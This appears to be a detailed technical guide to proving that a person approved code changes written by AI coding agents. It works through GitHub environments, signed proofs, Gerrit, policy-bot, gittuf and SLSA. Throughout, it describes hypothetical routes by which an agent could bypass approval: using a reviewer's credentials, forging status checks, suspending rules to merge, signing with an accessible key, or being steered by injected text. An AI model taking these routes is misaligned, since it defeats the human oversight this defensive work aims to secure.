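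Another new control, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, lets administrators list the accounts and events that may start a workflow. By default, anyone with write access can start one. The shop could reserve manual starts for the merging agent and a few maintainers. This would stop the coding agent from sending Dana repeated requests until she approved one by mistake, though it wouldn't replace her approval.

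### Shared secrets, signatures and short-lived identities

The shop can create the proof in three ways. The simplest is an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key. For a message m and a key K, it is

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m)),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, a and b are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, ‖ joins them end to end, and K is first adjusted to a standard length. To check the code, a program repeats the calculation with the same key. Every program that can check a proof can therefore also forge one. If the deployment system holds K, a thief who breaks into it can approve changes in Dana's name.

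With a public-key signature, the signing job signs the proof of approval with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create a new one. The public key doesn't need to be secret, but the checking program must get it from a place that agents cannot edit. If the key were a file in the shop's repository, an agent could propose replacing it with its own key.

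Notari, an open-source tool still in alpha, uses public-key signatures to record whether a change stays within a boundary that a person approved. The person signs a task and the file paths it may touch. A checking job then tests the change against that boundary and signs the result with its own key. A reviewer verifies the result with the job's public key and the head commit they expect. The person has approved the boundary, not the code, and Notari's documentation says people still need to review how the code behaves.

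With a short-lived identity, the shop stores no signing key in GitHub. When the job starts, GitHub can issue it a signed token that describes the job, including its repository, environment, workflow file and run. The job presents the token to a cloud service, which holds the private key and signs the payload only if the description meets the shop's conditions. Some services instead issue a certificate for a temporary key that the job creates.

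| | HMAC | Stored private key | Short-lived identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create a proof | Anyone with the shared key, including every checker | Anyone with the private key | Any job that meets the signing service's conditions |
| Who can check it | Only holders of the shared key | Anyone with the public key | Anyone with the service's public key or certificate |
| What a leak costs | Forgery until the shop replaces the key in the job and every checker | Forgery until the checkers stop accepting the key | Forgery until the stolen token, and any access it obtained, expires |

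A thief with a stored key can also write any date in the payload. A leak therefore casts doubt on every proof made with that key, even one dated a year earlier, unless the organization had already saved a copy elsewhere. A short-lived identity limits this damage, but a badly written condition for granting it can let the wrong job sign for months.

The cloud service's conditions need care because GitHub's default description leaves out the branch when a job uses an environment, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*. If an administrator deletes `payments-approval`, the next workflow that mentions the name recreates the environment without reviewers or a branch rule. Deleting the environment would also delete any key stored in it, but a cloud service that checks only the repository and the environment's name would accept jobs from the new environment. The shop should therefore also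 require the exact workflow file on main. Repositories created after 15 July 2026 have permanent ID numbers in the default description, which prevents a later owner of the same name from matching an old condition.

For most teams, a stored private key in a well-protected environment is easier to set up and explain. A company that already runs a cloud key service has good reason to use it, because no job holds the key. An HMAC makes sense only if one trusted system both creates and checks the proofs.

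### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature proves that a job had the key, or that a signing service accepted the job. It shows that a person approved the change only if the job could not have obtained the signature without that approval.

Suppose the shop runs the same workflow twice, once with Dana as a required reviewer and once after somebody has removed the list of reviewers. If the job doesn't check the review history, it could produce the payload above both times, with `"approver": "dana"` and a valid signature, even though only the first run involved Dana. Her name in the payload is only text, like a name in a commit trailer, so the signature doesn't prove that she approved the run.

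A short-lived identity does not solve this problem. GitHub's token records the account that started the run in its `actor` field, but it has no documented field for the account that approved the job. At the shop, `actor` would be the agent that merged the change, so an auditor who took it for the approver would be wrong about every change.

A company without required reviewers can still run a job on main that looks up Dana's approval in the pull request and signs what it finds. That proof shows that GitHub listed her approval of c1 at 14:07 on Tuesday. It is useful if somebody later alters or loses the original record, but nobody makes a second decision about the change, so the proof repeats any mistake in the first.

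### Approving a CI run on Copilot's changes

By default, GitHub requires a separate approval before it runs CI on Copilot's changes. A person gives it by clicking "Approve and run workflows", as they would for an outside contributor to an open-source project. The click allows the code to run in CI, but it does not count as a review or release the key in `payments-approval`.

The pause gives someone a chance to inspect the change before it runs where it could reach the repository's tokens and secrets. GitHub asks that person to check changes to workflow files especially closely. According to GitHub (2025), anyone with write access can approve a waiting run, and so can a program with permission to write to GitHub Actions, so the shop should not give its other agents that permission. GitHub deletes a run if nobody approves it within 30 days.

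GitHub made this approval optional in March 2026 because waiting for it delays the test results that Copilot's users need. GitHub warns that, without approval, unreviewed code from Copilot might gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. In June GitHub extended the requirement to pull requests created by its general automation account, `github-actions[bot]`. GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) explains that these pull requests previously could not run CI at all, so teams sometimes merged them untested.

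If the delay becomes a serious problem, the shop could first move every valuable secret into a protected environment and give CI jobs read-only access by default. Skipping the approval would then expose much less. The shop cannot assume that any such pause exists with another company's agent. It could have that agent work in a fork, a separate copy of the repository, because GitHub does not pass secrets to workflows triggered by a fork's pull request. The exception is the `pull_request_target` event, which runs the workflow from main with access to secrets. The shop should avoid that event or make sure the workflow never runs the fork's code.

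### What the shop has to trust

| Situation | Does a new proof still show a person's decision? | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can push only to its own branch | Yes, and c2 has no proof | The environment accepts only main |
| The agent can edit CI definitions | Yes, while its edits stay off main | The platform team reads every change to the signing and checking workflows |
| The agent holds a person's credentials | No, if that person is a reviewer for the environment | No agent can use a reviewer's login or token |
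| The agent has administrator rights | No, if they cover the environment | No agent administers the repository that holds the key |
| The code host or review service is itself compromised | No | GitHub releases the key only under the shop's rules |

Stolen credentials are as serious here as they are for ordinary approvals. Reviewers can approve or reject a waiting job by clicking a button or by using an access token with GitHub's API, an operation listed in AprovanLabs' catalogue. If Dana's token is on a machine where an agent runs, the agent could approve c2 in the pull request and then release the key to sign that approval. GitHub's instructions for approving a job don't include a fresh login, so releasing the job from the same account is no evidence that Dana was present.

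The design protects better against an agent that can change the approval rule on main but does not control the environment. That agent could still merge c2, but the deployment system would not install it without the proof. Keeping the signing workflow in a separate repository makes this case more likely, since administrator rights over the shop's code would not give access to the key.

If an attacker controls GitHub, the design offers little protection, because GitHub stores the approval, runs the job and releases the key.

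Engineers also have to approve each change twice and maintain another workflow. The shop could reasonably limit signed proofs to its high tier, with a separate environment and key for each owning team. An approval from the payments team could not then authorise a change to the login code.

### Checking the proofs and the key

An auditor should start with the list of changes that entered main rather than with the proofs. Every proof on file may be valid even though c2 has none, and the auditor can find that gap only by checking the list. For each high-tier change, the auditor finds the proof, verifies its signature, and compares the prior commit and tree it records with what main contains.

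The next step is to confirm that a person released the key. The payload includes the CI run number, and anyone who can read the repository can request that run's review history. The approver in that history should match the one named in the payload and should have been on the payments team that day. A signed proof from a run with no approval suggests that somebody overrode or removed the rule. The shop should save the review history with each proof, in case someone later deletes the run.

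The auditor then checks who could have changed the process. The reviewers, branch rule and override setting in the exported settings should match the baseline. The platform team should have approved every edit to the signing and checking workflows. The auditor may also need to ask about people who aren't administrators, since GitHub (2025) lets organizations create roles that can manage secrets or environments without full administrator rights. The shop should make a test change to an environment and a secret, see how each appears in the audit log, and then search for similar entries.

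The shop also needs a list of its keys, with the dates each went into and out of use. It should replace a key on a schedule, after anyone who could have copied it leaves, and whenever the key may have reached a job that should not have had it. Every replacement of the secret in GitHub should match an entry in the list. A replacement without a matching entry could mean that somebody installed their own key.

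The shop has to keep old public keys available so auditors can verify old proofs. With an HMAC, it would have to keep the old secret keys, and anyone who had one could still forge a proof with an old date. When the shop retires a key, it should therefore save a list of the hashes of all proofs made with it. If an auditor later finds a proof signed with the old key that is not on the list, the shop should treat the change as unapproved until Dana has explained it in person.

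## Keeping the approval in an external review system

In both arrangements so far, GitHub stores Dana's approval and decides whether it is enough, so the shop has no independent record to compare with GitHub's. An external review system moves some of this work to a separate service. In the fullest version, Dana logs in to the service, which checks her identity and stores her decision with the hash of c1. The service then either reports the result to the code host as a required check or merges the change itself.

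Gerrit, the review server that Chromium uses, can do all of this. Palantir's *policy-bot* only checks whether the reviews on GitHub satisfy a written policy. A change-management system such as ServiceNow holds a ticket that somebody must approve before a deployment.

| | Gerrit | policy-bot | Change ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose login identifies the approver | Gerrit's | GitHub's | The ticket system's |
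| Where the decision is | Gerrit | GitHub | The ticket system |
| Where the rule is | `project.config`, on a special branch in Gerrit | `.policy.yml` on the target branch, or a shared policy | The ticket system, with a setting on GitHub that turns the gate on |
| Who can edit the rule | Project owners | Anyone who can get an edit to the policy file merged | The ticket system's administrators; GitHub administrators can turn off the gate |
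| What it blocks | The merge | The merge | The deployment |

### Gerrit's labels and submit requirements

Gerrit stores the code as well as the reviews. Reviewers vote on labels, such as Code-Review, but a vote has no effect on merging unless a submit requirement refers to it. Gerrit's *Submit Requirements* explains that each requirement has an expression for what a change needs, and can have others for which changes it covers and when an exception applies. For the refund limit, the shop could create a Payments-Review label, let only the payments team vote on it, and add this requirement:

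```text
[submit-requirement "Payments-Review"]
  applicableIf = file:\"^(payments/.*|config/refunds[.]yml)$\"
  submittableIf = label:Payments-Review=MAX,user=non_contributor AND -label:Payments-Review=MIN
```

A change to these files then needs the highest vote from somebody who isn't its uploader, author or committer, and anyone can block it with the lowest vote. The rule does not exclude Sam, who asked the agent for the change, so the shop would still have to prevent him from approving it.

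Gerrit can also apply a requirement when the changed lines contain certain text. A rule that looks for `refund_limit` in every file would catch edits that a path rule misses. Another option requires a vote from every human reviewer on the change. This option ignores accounts in Gerrit's Service Users group, but an agent's account counts as human until somebody adds it to that group.

The requirements are in a file on a branch called `refs/meta/config`, and so are the access rules, according to Gerrit's *Project Configuration File Format*. A team can review edits to these files like any other code. However, project owners can also change the requirements through Gerrit's API, or by pushing to the branch if they have permission, so no agent should have an owner's access. A project can inherit requirements from a parent project, and by default it cannot override them. Several of Gerrit's sample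 requirements allow overriding, so a team that copies one should remove the line that allows it.

If the agent uploads c2 as a new version of the change, Gerrit's default settings for Code-Review drop Dana's vote. The shop should give Payments-Review the same settings, because some alternatives would keep her vote. One copies votes whenever the new version changes the same list of files, so it would copy Dana's vote to c2, which only adds a zero in a file that c1 already changed. Another copies votes when the uploader belongs to a chosen group. Gerrit lets that group include agents, which would be dangerous.

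Gerrit normally performs the merge, and a bot can start it. On the review site for Fuchsia, Google's open-source operating system, a change's author can opt in to automatic merging. According to Fuchsia's *Gerrit auto-submit*, a bot starts the final checks once the change has its approvals, and the change merges if they pass.

### The refund change under policy-bot

A team that wants to stay on GitHub could install *policy-bot*. The bot reads its policy from the target branch, so an agent's edits to `.policy.yml` have no effect until they merge. The file can refer to a policy in another repository. If a repository has no `.policy.yml`, the bot uses a shared policy from the organization's `.github` repository. *policies* records that the software company balena kept its policies in one central repository before moving them to `.github` repositories. The team's agents should have no write access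 to the repository that holds the shared policy. The platform team should also own `.policy.yml`, because adding that file would replace the shared policy.

The part of the policy that covers the refund limit might look like this:

```yaml
policy:
  approval:
    - the payments team has approved
  disapproval:
    requires:
      teams: ["shop/payments"]
approval_rules:
  - name: the payments team has approved
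    if:
      changed_files:
        paths:
          - "^payments/.*$"
          - "^config/refunds\\.yml$"
    options:
      invalidate_on_push: true
      methods:
        comments: []
        github_review: true
    requires:
      count: 1
      teams: ["shop/payments"]
```

The refund change would then go through these steps:

1. The agent opens the pull request. The bot sees that c1 changes `config/refunds.yml` and posts a "pending" status on c1.
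2. At 14:05 Dana approves c1 on GitHub. The bot confirms that she belongs to the payments team and changes the status to "success".
3. At 14:09 the agent pushes c2. GitHub accepts a required check only on the latest commit, as GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains, so it blocks the merge even before the bot responds.
4. The bot finds that Dana approved before the push and posts "pending" on c2.
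5. Dana reads c2 and asks for a correction. The agent's next commit needs her approval again.

Step 4 depends on `invalidate_on_push`, which is off by default. Without it, the bot could count Dana's earlier approval and post "success" on c2. Even with the setting on, *policy-bot* compares the times of the approval and the push, not the commit hashes. If Dana still has c1 on her screen at 14:10 and clicks approve, the bot might count her approval towards c2. The shop should test this case and keep GitHub's own stale-approval dismissal enabled.

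GitHub stopped supplying push times in 2023, so the bot estimates them. Its estimate is never earlier than the real push time. An error can therefore make the bot reject a valid approval, but not accept an old one. A reviewer who approves within seconds of a push may have to approve again.

By default, *policy-bot* also counts a comment with a thumbs-up as approval, which is weak evidence because others can edit the comment. The empty `comments` list in the example should turn this off, but the shop should test it. If the policy names nobody who can disapprove, a request for changes has no effect on the bot's status. A rule that leaves out `count` defaults to requiring zero approvals. *policy-bot* can simulate how a pull request would fare without particular users' reviews. The shop could use this to check whether the policy ever passes only because of an agent's account.

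### Failing closed

If the bot is down when c2 arrives, nothing posts a status on c2. GitHub shows "Waiting for status to be reported" and blocks the merge. The control therefore fails closed, meaning that an outage blocks changes instead of letting them through (failing open).

The protection is weaker if the bot stops working after posting "success" on c1. If Dana then notices a mistake and requests changes, the bot cannot withdraw its status, so the required check remains green. GitHub's own review rules would have to block the merge.

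The service should also report a failure when it cannot reach a decision. GitHub treats "neutral" and "skipped" as passing results, and a CI job skipped because of a condition reports "success". Using a CI job to fetch the review service's decision is therefore riskier than having the service report its status directly.

By default, GitLab allows a merge request to merge even if an external check fails, unless the team selects "Status checks must succeed", according to GitLab's *External status checks*. A check also fails if it stays pending for more than two minutes, which is too short for most human reviews. The review service would therefore have to report success later, once Dana had approved the change.

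Failing closed can block harmless work too. CircleCI's *Required or no-op status check missing after enabling the GitHub App* describes pull requests that stay blocked because the CI service reports a check under a new name while GitHub still requires the old one. An administrator under pressure might remove the requirement. The shop should decide in advance who may do that in an emergency, and investigate each removal afterwards like any other weakening of the rule. Gerrit's requirements can include an emergency exception, which marks the requirement as overridden.

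### Accepting the check only from the service

GitHub must be set to accept the required check only from the intended app, because otherwise an agent with write access could post "success" under the bot's name. According to GitHub's *Ensure required status checks provided by the intended app* (2021), new required checks have since 2021 accepted results by default only from the app that most recently reported them. Older checks still accepted results from any app until somebody updated them, so the shop should confirm that the setting names the right app.

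Detecting a forged status afterwards is not enough. On older versions of GitHub Enterprise that lack the setting, *policy-bot* looks for forged statuses, records them and replaces them with failures. According to its documentation, someone with good timing can still merge before the forged status is replaced.

GitLab does not offer the same protection for external checks. According to GitLab's *External Status Checks API*, anyone with at least the Developer role can use a personal access token to report a result, so an agent whose account has that role could pass its own check. GitLab rejects any result that does not name the current head commit. This stops an old result for c1 from passing c2, but the agent could still forge a result for c2. A safer design would let only the service's account merge into main, and the service would merge a change only after finding Dana's decision in its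 own records.

### Tickets that gate deployment

Many companies already require a ticket before they change a live system. GitHub can make a deployment wait for that ticket through a custom deployment protection rule, a feature still in public preview. GitHub's *Configuring custom deployment protection rules* lists ServiceNow as an official partner.

When a job references a protected environment, GitHub pauses the job and notifies an app connected to the ticket system. According to GitHub's *Creating custom deployment protection rules*, the app should verify that the message came from GitHub before it replies "approved" or "rejected". If no answer arrives within 30 days, the job fails, so this gate also fails closed. In private repositories, the feature requires GitHub Enterprise.

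The ticket system's administrators decide who can approve a ticket, but a team turns on the gate in the GitHub environment's settings, so an agent that administers the repository could turn it off. A job could also avoid the gate by not naming the environment. According to *GitHub Actions Deployment Protection Rules Integration*, a guide from Ivanti, another maker of change-management software, the gate never starts if the repository has no environment. The shop should keep its deployment credentials inside the environment, so a job that avoids the gate cannot reach the live servers. GitHub says this kind of gate is incompatible with jobs that set `deployment: false`, so the shop should test whether such a job can read the credentials.

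A ticket titled "Raise the refund limit" could describe either c1 or c2, so the ticket needs the hash of the merged commit, and the app has to compare it with the hash of the commit that the job would deploy. If a deployment contains several merges, the ticket should list them all. The app can also attach a short report with the ticket number and the hash to the deployment on GitHub.

Since the gate acts after the merge, c2 may already be on main while the ticket waits. Other engineers could build on it, which would make it harder to remove. So a ticket can add a decision about the release, but the shop still needs an approval before the merge.

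### What the shop has to trust

The separation helps only if these assumptions hold:

- **The service's administrators are trustworthy.** They may be able to change the rule or the stored decisions, so no agent should have their access. Ideally, they should be different people from GitHub's administrators.
- **The service's credentials on the code host are safe.** Anyone with the private key for *policy-bot* can post a "success" that GitHub accepts as genuine. The app has only read access to repository administration, so the key does not let a thief change the branch rules.
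- **An agent cannot log in as the approver.** The service needs the same protection against borrowed sessions as the code host, such as Chromium's security key requirement. The bot relies on Dana's GitHub account and adds no login of its own.
- **No other route leads into the branch.** On GitHub, an account with bypass rights can ignore the required check. Gerrit has a push option that merges a change without review, so the shop should allow few accounts, and no agents, to use it.

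Suppose an agent administers the GitHub repository but has no access to the external review service, which stores decisions in its own records. The agent cannot add an approval from Dana to those records, but it can remove the required check, merge c2 and restore the check. The shop could not block the merge, but the service's records would still show a decision on c1 and none on c2.

The deployment system can restore the block by checking Dana's approval in the service instead of on GitHub. This is simple with Gerrit if the shop deploys from Gerrit's repository and uses the GitHub repository only as a copy. The agent could then alter the copy without affecting customers.

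Using *policy-bot* offers less benefit because Dana's decision remains on GitHub. The agent can't change a policy kept in another repository, but the shop has to save its own copy of each review and result, along with the policy version the bot used.

An attacker who controls the external service could add false decisions to its records. If Dana signs her decisions with her own key, the shop can verify her signatures with a tool such as gittuf, which would help it detect the false ones.

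### Matching decisions to merges

An auditor should compare the service's decisions with the merged commits in both directions, taking the merges from the Git history of main and the decisions directly from the service. A decision matches a merge only if both have the same repository, target branch and approved commit, and the decision came before the merge. After a squash or rebase, the auditor also needs the saved link between the approved commit and the new one.

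In one invented week at the shop, the comparison might show:

| Change | Decision in the service | Commit that merged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift cards | g1, Monday 10:02 | g1, Monday 10:20 | Match |
| Refund limit | c1, Tuesday 14:05 | c2, Tuesday 14:10 | Merge without a decision, and decision without a merge |
| Login timeout | a1, Wednesday 16:40 | a1, Wednesday 16:12 | The decision came too late |
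| Price display | p1, Thursday 11:30 | None | Decision without a merge |
| Refund emails | None | e1, Friday 09:15 | Merge without a decision |

An auditor who matched only pull request numbers would pass the change to the refund limit, since its pull request has both an approval and a merge. Comparing totals would not help either, because there were four decisions and four merges that week.

A merge with a late decision, or with none, needs an explanation from the person responsible. A decision without a merge is often harmless, because teams abandon changes or merge them after the audit period ends. But it can also mean that a different commit was merged, or that the code went into another branch. The auditor should ask some of the named approvers whether they remember these decisions. If Dana has never heard of p1, somebody may have used her account or altered the service's records.

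Gerrit's API reports the status of each submit requirement, including `OVERRIDDEN` for an exception and `FORCED` for a push that merged without review. The auditor should list both separately from ordinary approvals. By default, Gerrit lets people vote after a change has merged, so a high vote doesn't prove that the change was approved before it merged.

### The costs of another service

The shop has to patch, back up and monitor the service, and the service's access to the code host makes it an attractive target. Gerrit is the hardest to adopt because engineers have to change how they submit and review code. *policy-bot* is easier to add, and the shop can run several copies to reduce outages, but it is less independent of GitHub.

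An external system can also let someone approve a change without seeing the code. Dana sees the diff in Gerrit and on GitHub, but someone who approves a ticket may see only a risk rating, a planned release time and a summary that the agent may have written. The ticket should link to the exact diff and state whether the approver is expected to read it.

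## Signing approvals so that others can verify them

An external review service gives the shop a second record, but anyone who consults it has to trust the service to report Dana's decision correctly. Dana could instead sign the decision with her own private key. A deployment system or customer with her public key could then check the signature without querying GitHub, and an attacker who controlled GitHub's database could not forge a new one. The CI proof is also signed, but by a job that looks up what GitHub has recorded about Dana.

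The open-source tool gittuf stores signed approvals in the Git repository, together with the approval rule and a log of changes to each branch. Anyone who can read the repository can verify all three. The source track in version 1.2 of SLSA defines a short signed summary for people who don't want to replay the whole history.

### What gittuf protects against

According to *design-document.md*, gittuf is designed on the assumption that an attacker may control any developer, any bot or the code host itself. The attacker might weaken the rules, tamper with the log, or let in a change that breaks the rules. A gittuf policy can require several people to sign any change to the rules, which would make it harder for a script to suspend the rules, as one did at Bashi AI. The log still shows a rule change after somebody reverses it.

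The threat model leaves out freeze attacks, in which the host keeps serving old data, because developers who talk to each other would soon notice. A deployment system can't detect an attack that way, so the shop should have it compare the host's newest log entry with a copy from another source.

The host also still controls who can push. An agent with administrator rights on GitHub could put c2 on main, but c2 would fail gittuf's verification. The shop's customers are safe only if the deployment system runs that verification and does not install commits that fail it.

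### Keys, rules and the log

Trust in a gittuf policy starts with root keys, which belong to the repository's owners. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, who designed gittuf, give an example policy in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (2025). Two of its three root keys must sign any change to the list of root keys. Another three keys control the main rule file, and two of those must sign any change to it, so a rogue administrator cannot change the rules alone.

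Customers have no earlier keys against which to check the first root keys. They can get the root keys from the shop by a separate route or accept whatever keys the repository contains on first use. If the host is already compromised and a customer accepts its keys, the attacker's signatures will pass every later check. The shop should therefore publish the keys' fingerprints (short hashes that identify them) somewhere GitHub does not control.

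A gittuf rule file lists keys and states how many of them must authorise a change to a branch, a tag or a group of files. Key holders can extend their own authority to others. In the example, Alice alone controls the folder for the iOS app, so she can let two colleagues change it without anyone else's signature. She could add an agent's key in the same way, so a team has to read every rule file to know which keys can authorise a change. gittuf accepts any key where no rule applies, so a successful check of an uncovered `hotfix` branch would not prove that a person approved the change.

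The log is called the reference state log. Each entry records a branch, the commit it now points to and the hash of the previous log entry. The person or program that pushed the change signs the entry. Anyone who deletes or reorders entries breaks the chain of hashes. If the host shows different logs to different developers, those whose entries are missing will notice when they next fetch the log. The log also records changes to the rules, so gittuf can check each merge against the rule in force at the time.

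When a bad change enters a branch, somebody adds a signed note that marks its entry for gittuf to skip, then adds a commit that restores the last good files. Yelgundhalli and colleagues also treat later changes to the same branch as invalid, because those changes build on the bad one. If c2 entered main on Tuesday and nobody ran the verification until Friday, the engineers would have to reapply three days of work.

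### What a signed approval contains

gittuf stores approvals as in-toto attestations. in-toto is a framework for signed statements about how people and programs made a piece of software. Each statement identifies its subject, usually by a hash, and gives the type of claim and its details. For the refund change, Dana's approval would contain three fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
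| `TargetRef` | `refs/heads/main` | Limits the approval to one branch |
| `FromTargetID` | m0 | Stops someone from reusing the approval after main has changed |
| `ToTargetID` | T1 | Names the exact files that main should contain after the merge |

As with the CI proof, the check fails if c2 merges or if another team's m1 enters main first. The approval must appear in the log before the merge, so nobody can add a missing one afterwards. The log is better evidence of this order than of the exact time, because the signer's own computer normally supplies the timestamp.

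Rules for files need a separate test. According to gittuf's description, it checks the key that signed each commit that changed a protected file. A rule that lists only the payments team's keys might therefore reject c1, which the agent signed, even though Dana approved it. She might then have to squash the change and sign the new commit herself.

### Two of Alice, Bob and Carol

In the published policy, two of Alice, Bob and Carol must authorise any change to main. One of them signs an approval, then another updates main and signs the log entry, which counts as the second authorisation. gittuf ignores an approval from the key that signed the log entry, so nobody can use one key for both authorisations.

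Now suppose that Carol's key belongs to an agent:

| Keys that authorise the change | People involved if an agent holds Carol's key | People involved if no agent holds a key |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 2 | 2 |
| Alice and Carol | 1 | 2 |
| Bob and Carol | 1 | 2 |

All three pairs pass verification in both cases. An agent holding Carol's key could write a change, sign the approval and leave Alice to push it. The only approval in the repository would then be the agent's. If Alice had also requested the change, she would be the only person who took part.

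In general, if a rule requires *t* keys and agents can use *a* of them, it guarantees that at least *t* − *a* people approved the change, or none if *a* is at least *t*. This assumes that each person has only one key on the list, because the rule in this example counts keys.

If no agent holds a key, every change to main involves two people, no matter who wrote the code. However, one of them may only have pushed the merge. A team that wants two reviews should either require three keys or state that whoever pushes the merge must also have read the change.

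Taking away the agent's key also prevents it from completing merges, because the log entry needs a signature from an authorised key. A team that wants to keep its merging agent could add the agent's key as a fourth and raise the number of required signatures to three, so that at least two would have to come from people.

### Turning GitHub approvals into attestations

Most reviewers would rather click GitHub's approve button than run a signing command. gittuf's *github-app* describes an app that writes an approval attestation to the repository when someone approves a pull request. The app also adds a status check that shows whether the approvals satisfy the gittuf policy, so a team can block the merge as well as the deployment.

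The app signs these attestations with its own key. An owner first adds that key to the root of trust in a special role, as gittuf's *addgithubapp.go* shows. The signature therefore proves that the app recorded an approval from Dana's GitHub account, not that Dana signed anything. If an agent approves c2 through her account, the app will still produce a valid attestation. GitHub could also send the app a false approval, and someone who stole the app's key could forge an attestation of anybody's approval.

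The app needs permission to push to the repository. OpenSSF hosts a copy for public repositories. A company can, however, run its own copy to control the key, though the app still depends on GitHub for the approvals.

In June 2026, *Use a config value to choose whether to use the github API* (adityasaky, 2026) added a setting that controls whether the app gets the merged tree from GitHub or calculates it itself. If the app relies on GitHub for the tree, a compromised host might get it to sign T2 when Dana had approved T1, so the shop should have the app calculate the tree itself.

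### Tests of gittuf and SourceFabric

Yelgundhalli and colleagues, who designed gittuf, compared its design with seven past attacks on source code and concluded that it would have protected against all of them. They did not test this experimentally. In one of the attacks, the attackers apparently used a developer's stolen cookies to add malicious code through GitHub's website to a repository of Top.gg, a directory of chat bots. The developer's SSH key seems to have stayed safe, so the attackers could not have produced the signature that gittuf requires. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop may be able to use both the cookies and the SSH key, so gittuf may not give the same protection against an agent.

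The speed tests used the repositories of Git itself and of Kubernetes, a large system for running software on many servers. The Kubernetes test had more than 2,400 keys and 30 rules covering almost 12,000 files.

| Pushes to verify | Git, branch and tag rules | Kubernetes, branch rule | Kubernetes, branch and file rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 2.9 s |
| 100 | 0.7 s | 2.7 s | 47.1 s |
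| 1,000 | 1.5 s | 22.1 s | 412.7 s |

gittuf's data made the repositories between 0.70% and 3.62% larger. These costs are small for most teams. For a company with 30,000 merges a day, however, verification with file rules at the last rate in the table would take about three and a half hours of computing for each day's merges. A branch rule alone would take about 11 minutes. The researchers added log entries to existing histories, so the tests measured speed and storage, not how reliably engineers protect their keys or read what they sign.

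gittuf originally required a separate policy for each repository. In 2026, Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, in *SourceFabric*, presented an extension that lets many repositories share signed policies. A security team could publish one rule that two people must authorise changes to main. Each repository would then have a signed list of the policies it uses, where to find them and whose keys to trust. A change has to satisfy every policy on the list, so a weak policy cannot cancel a strict one.

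Ordinary developers cannot change the list, but a repository's administrators can remove a shared policy from it. The log records each removal. The security team should therefore watch for them, and no agent should hold an administrator's key.

SourceFabric stored about 42 KB of policy data for ten shared policies, compared with 4.5 KB for a single local policy with the same rules. The first download and check took 4.8 to 5.7 seconds. If a developer's copy already contained the policies, the first check took 1.2 to 1.7 seconds. Later checks took about 0.1 seconds, similar to gittuf alone.

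### The SLSA source track

A customer may want to know how a company controls its code without learning how gittuf works. The source track of SLSA describes those controls in four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

| Level | What it requires | What it says about the refund change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control | The new limit belongs to an identifiable revision |
| 2 | A preserved history and signed evidence about each new revision | The evidence shows who changed main, when, and which controls applied |
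| 3 | Enforcement of the organization's own rules on protected branches | The rule requiring Dana's approval was in force |
| 4 | Agreement from two trusted persons before the change enters a protected branch | Dana and somebody else agreed to it |

A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. Level 4 requires two trusted people, who can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If an agent uploads c1 from its own account, the uploader is not a trusted person, so the shop would need a second reviewer in addition to Dana. If the agent used Sam's account instead, the records would list Sam as the uploader, and the change would appear to meet level 4 with one review. The standard does not mention AI agents, so a company should say whether the person who gave an agent its task counts as one of the two.

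Because reviews must cover the final revision, both people would have to agree to c2. Reviewers must also be able to see clearly what accepting the change would do.

SLSA also requires continuity of controls. An organization has to name the revision from which it has enforced each control without a break, and it can claim nothing about earlier revisions. If somebody suspends the approval rule for even ten seconds and merges c2, continuity ends, and the shop has to start again from a later revision. SignPath's *Pipeline Policies for GitHub* applies a similar rule in a commercial code-signing service. Its sample policy requires two approvals and gives a date from which GitHub must have enforced them. The sample also lets some accounts bypass the rules, so a team that copies it should check which accounts those are.

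The result goes into a source verification summary attestation, a signed statement that lists the revision, its repository, the issuer, the time, the policy and the level the revision reached. It doesn't name Dana, so the customer needs the more detailed evidence behind the summary to find out who approved the change. SLSA lets each source control system choose the format of that evidence.

Two gaps in the summary could mislead a customer. SLSA defines a level 4, but its list of level values stops at 3, so the customer should ask how the issuer reports two-party review. SLSA also still leaves open whether the summary should include the length of continuity, so a summary issued soon after a lapse may look the same as one issued after a year of unbroken control.

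### Whether a coding agent can be a trusted robot

SLSA lets an organization permanently exempt a trusted robot from a rule, such as the requirement that two people review a change before it is merged. The standard's examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a program uses, and bots that move code between repositories. A trusted robot must work in explicitly defined contexts, and no single party may be able to influence its identity or codebase.

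A coding agent could meet the wording of this definition if the shop limited it to one folder, pinned the versions of its program and model, and required two people to change either. But the agent also acts on text it reads. Somebody who can write an issue, a code comment or a web page that the agent opens may be able to steer what it produces. That person could get a chosen change into main without touching the agent's codebase, which defeats the purpose of the definition.

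Outsiders influence Dependabot too, because each package update contains whatever the package's maintainer put there, and that is a good reason to be careful with it. But a small program can confirm that a Dependabot pull request changes only version numbers, while no comparable program exists to check that an agent's new refund code does what the shop wants.

The exemption is therefore reasonable only if a separate program can fully check what the agent is allowed to produce, such as a file regenerated from a fixed template. An agent that writes payments code from free-form instructions should not get it.

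A trusted robot does not count as a trusted person, so its approval cannot be one of the two that level 4 requires. The shop should label the robot's changes as exempt from review and give customers a list of those changes.

### Who can use the signing key

SLSA lets organizations add their own claims to a summary and define what they mean, as long as the names start with `ORG_SOURCE_`. The shop could define one called `ORG_SOURCE_HUMAN_APPROVED`. But if an agent can use the key that signs the summary, it can attach this claim to c2, and the signature will be valid. The same is true of a "human approved" field in any other attestation. Like Dana's name in the CI proof, the field is only text, so if an agent can use the signing key, the field is no better evidence of approval than the agent's own report.

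So the value of the field depends on who can use the key:

| Where the key is | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| In a file on a laptop where an agent runs | Dana or the agent signed |
| In a program that stays unlocked and signs on request | Dana or the agent signed, although the agent may be unable to copy the key |
| In the gittuf app | The app recorded an approval from Dana's GitHub account |
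| In a CI secret | A job obtained the key under whatever conditions protected it |
| On a hardware key that needs a touch for every signature | Somebody who had Dana's hardware key was present |

Once a developer has set up gittuf, its add-on for Git automatically creates and signs a log entry whenever the developer pushes. If an agent pushes from Alice's laptop and her key is available there, the entry may carry her signature and count as one of the two authorisations for main, even if she doesn't know about the push.

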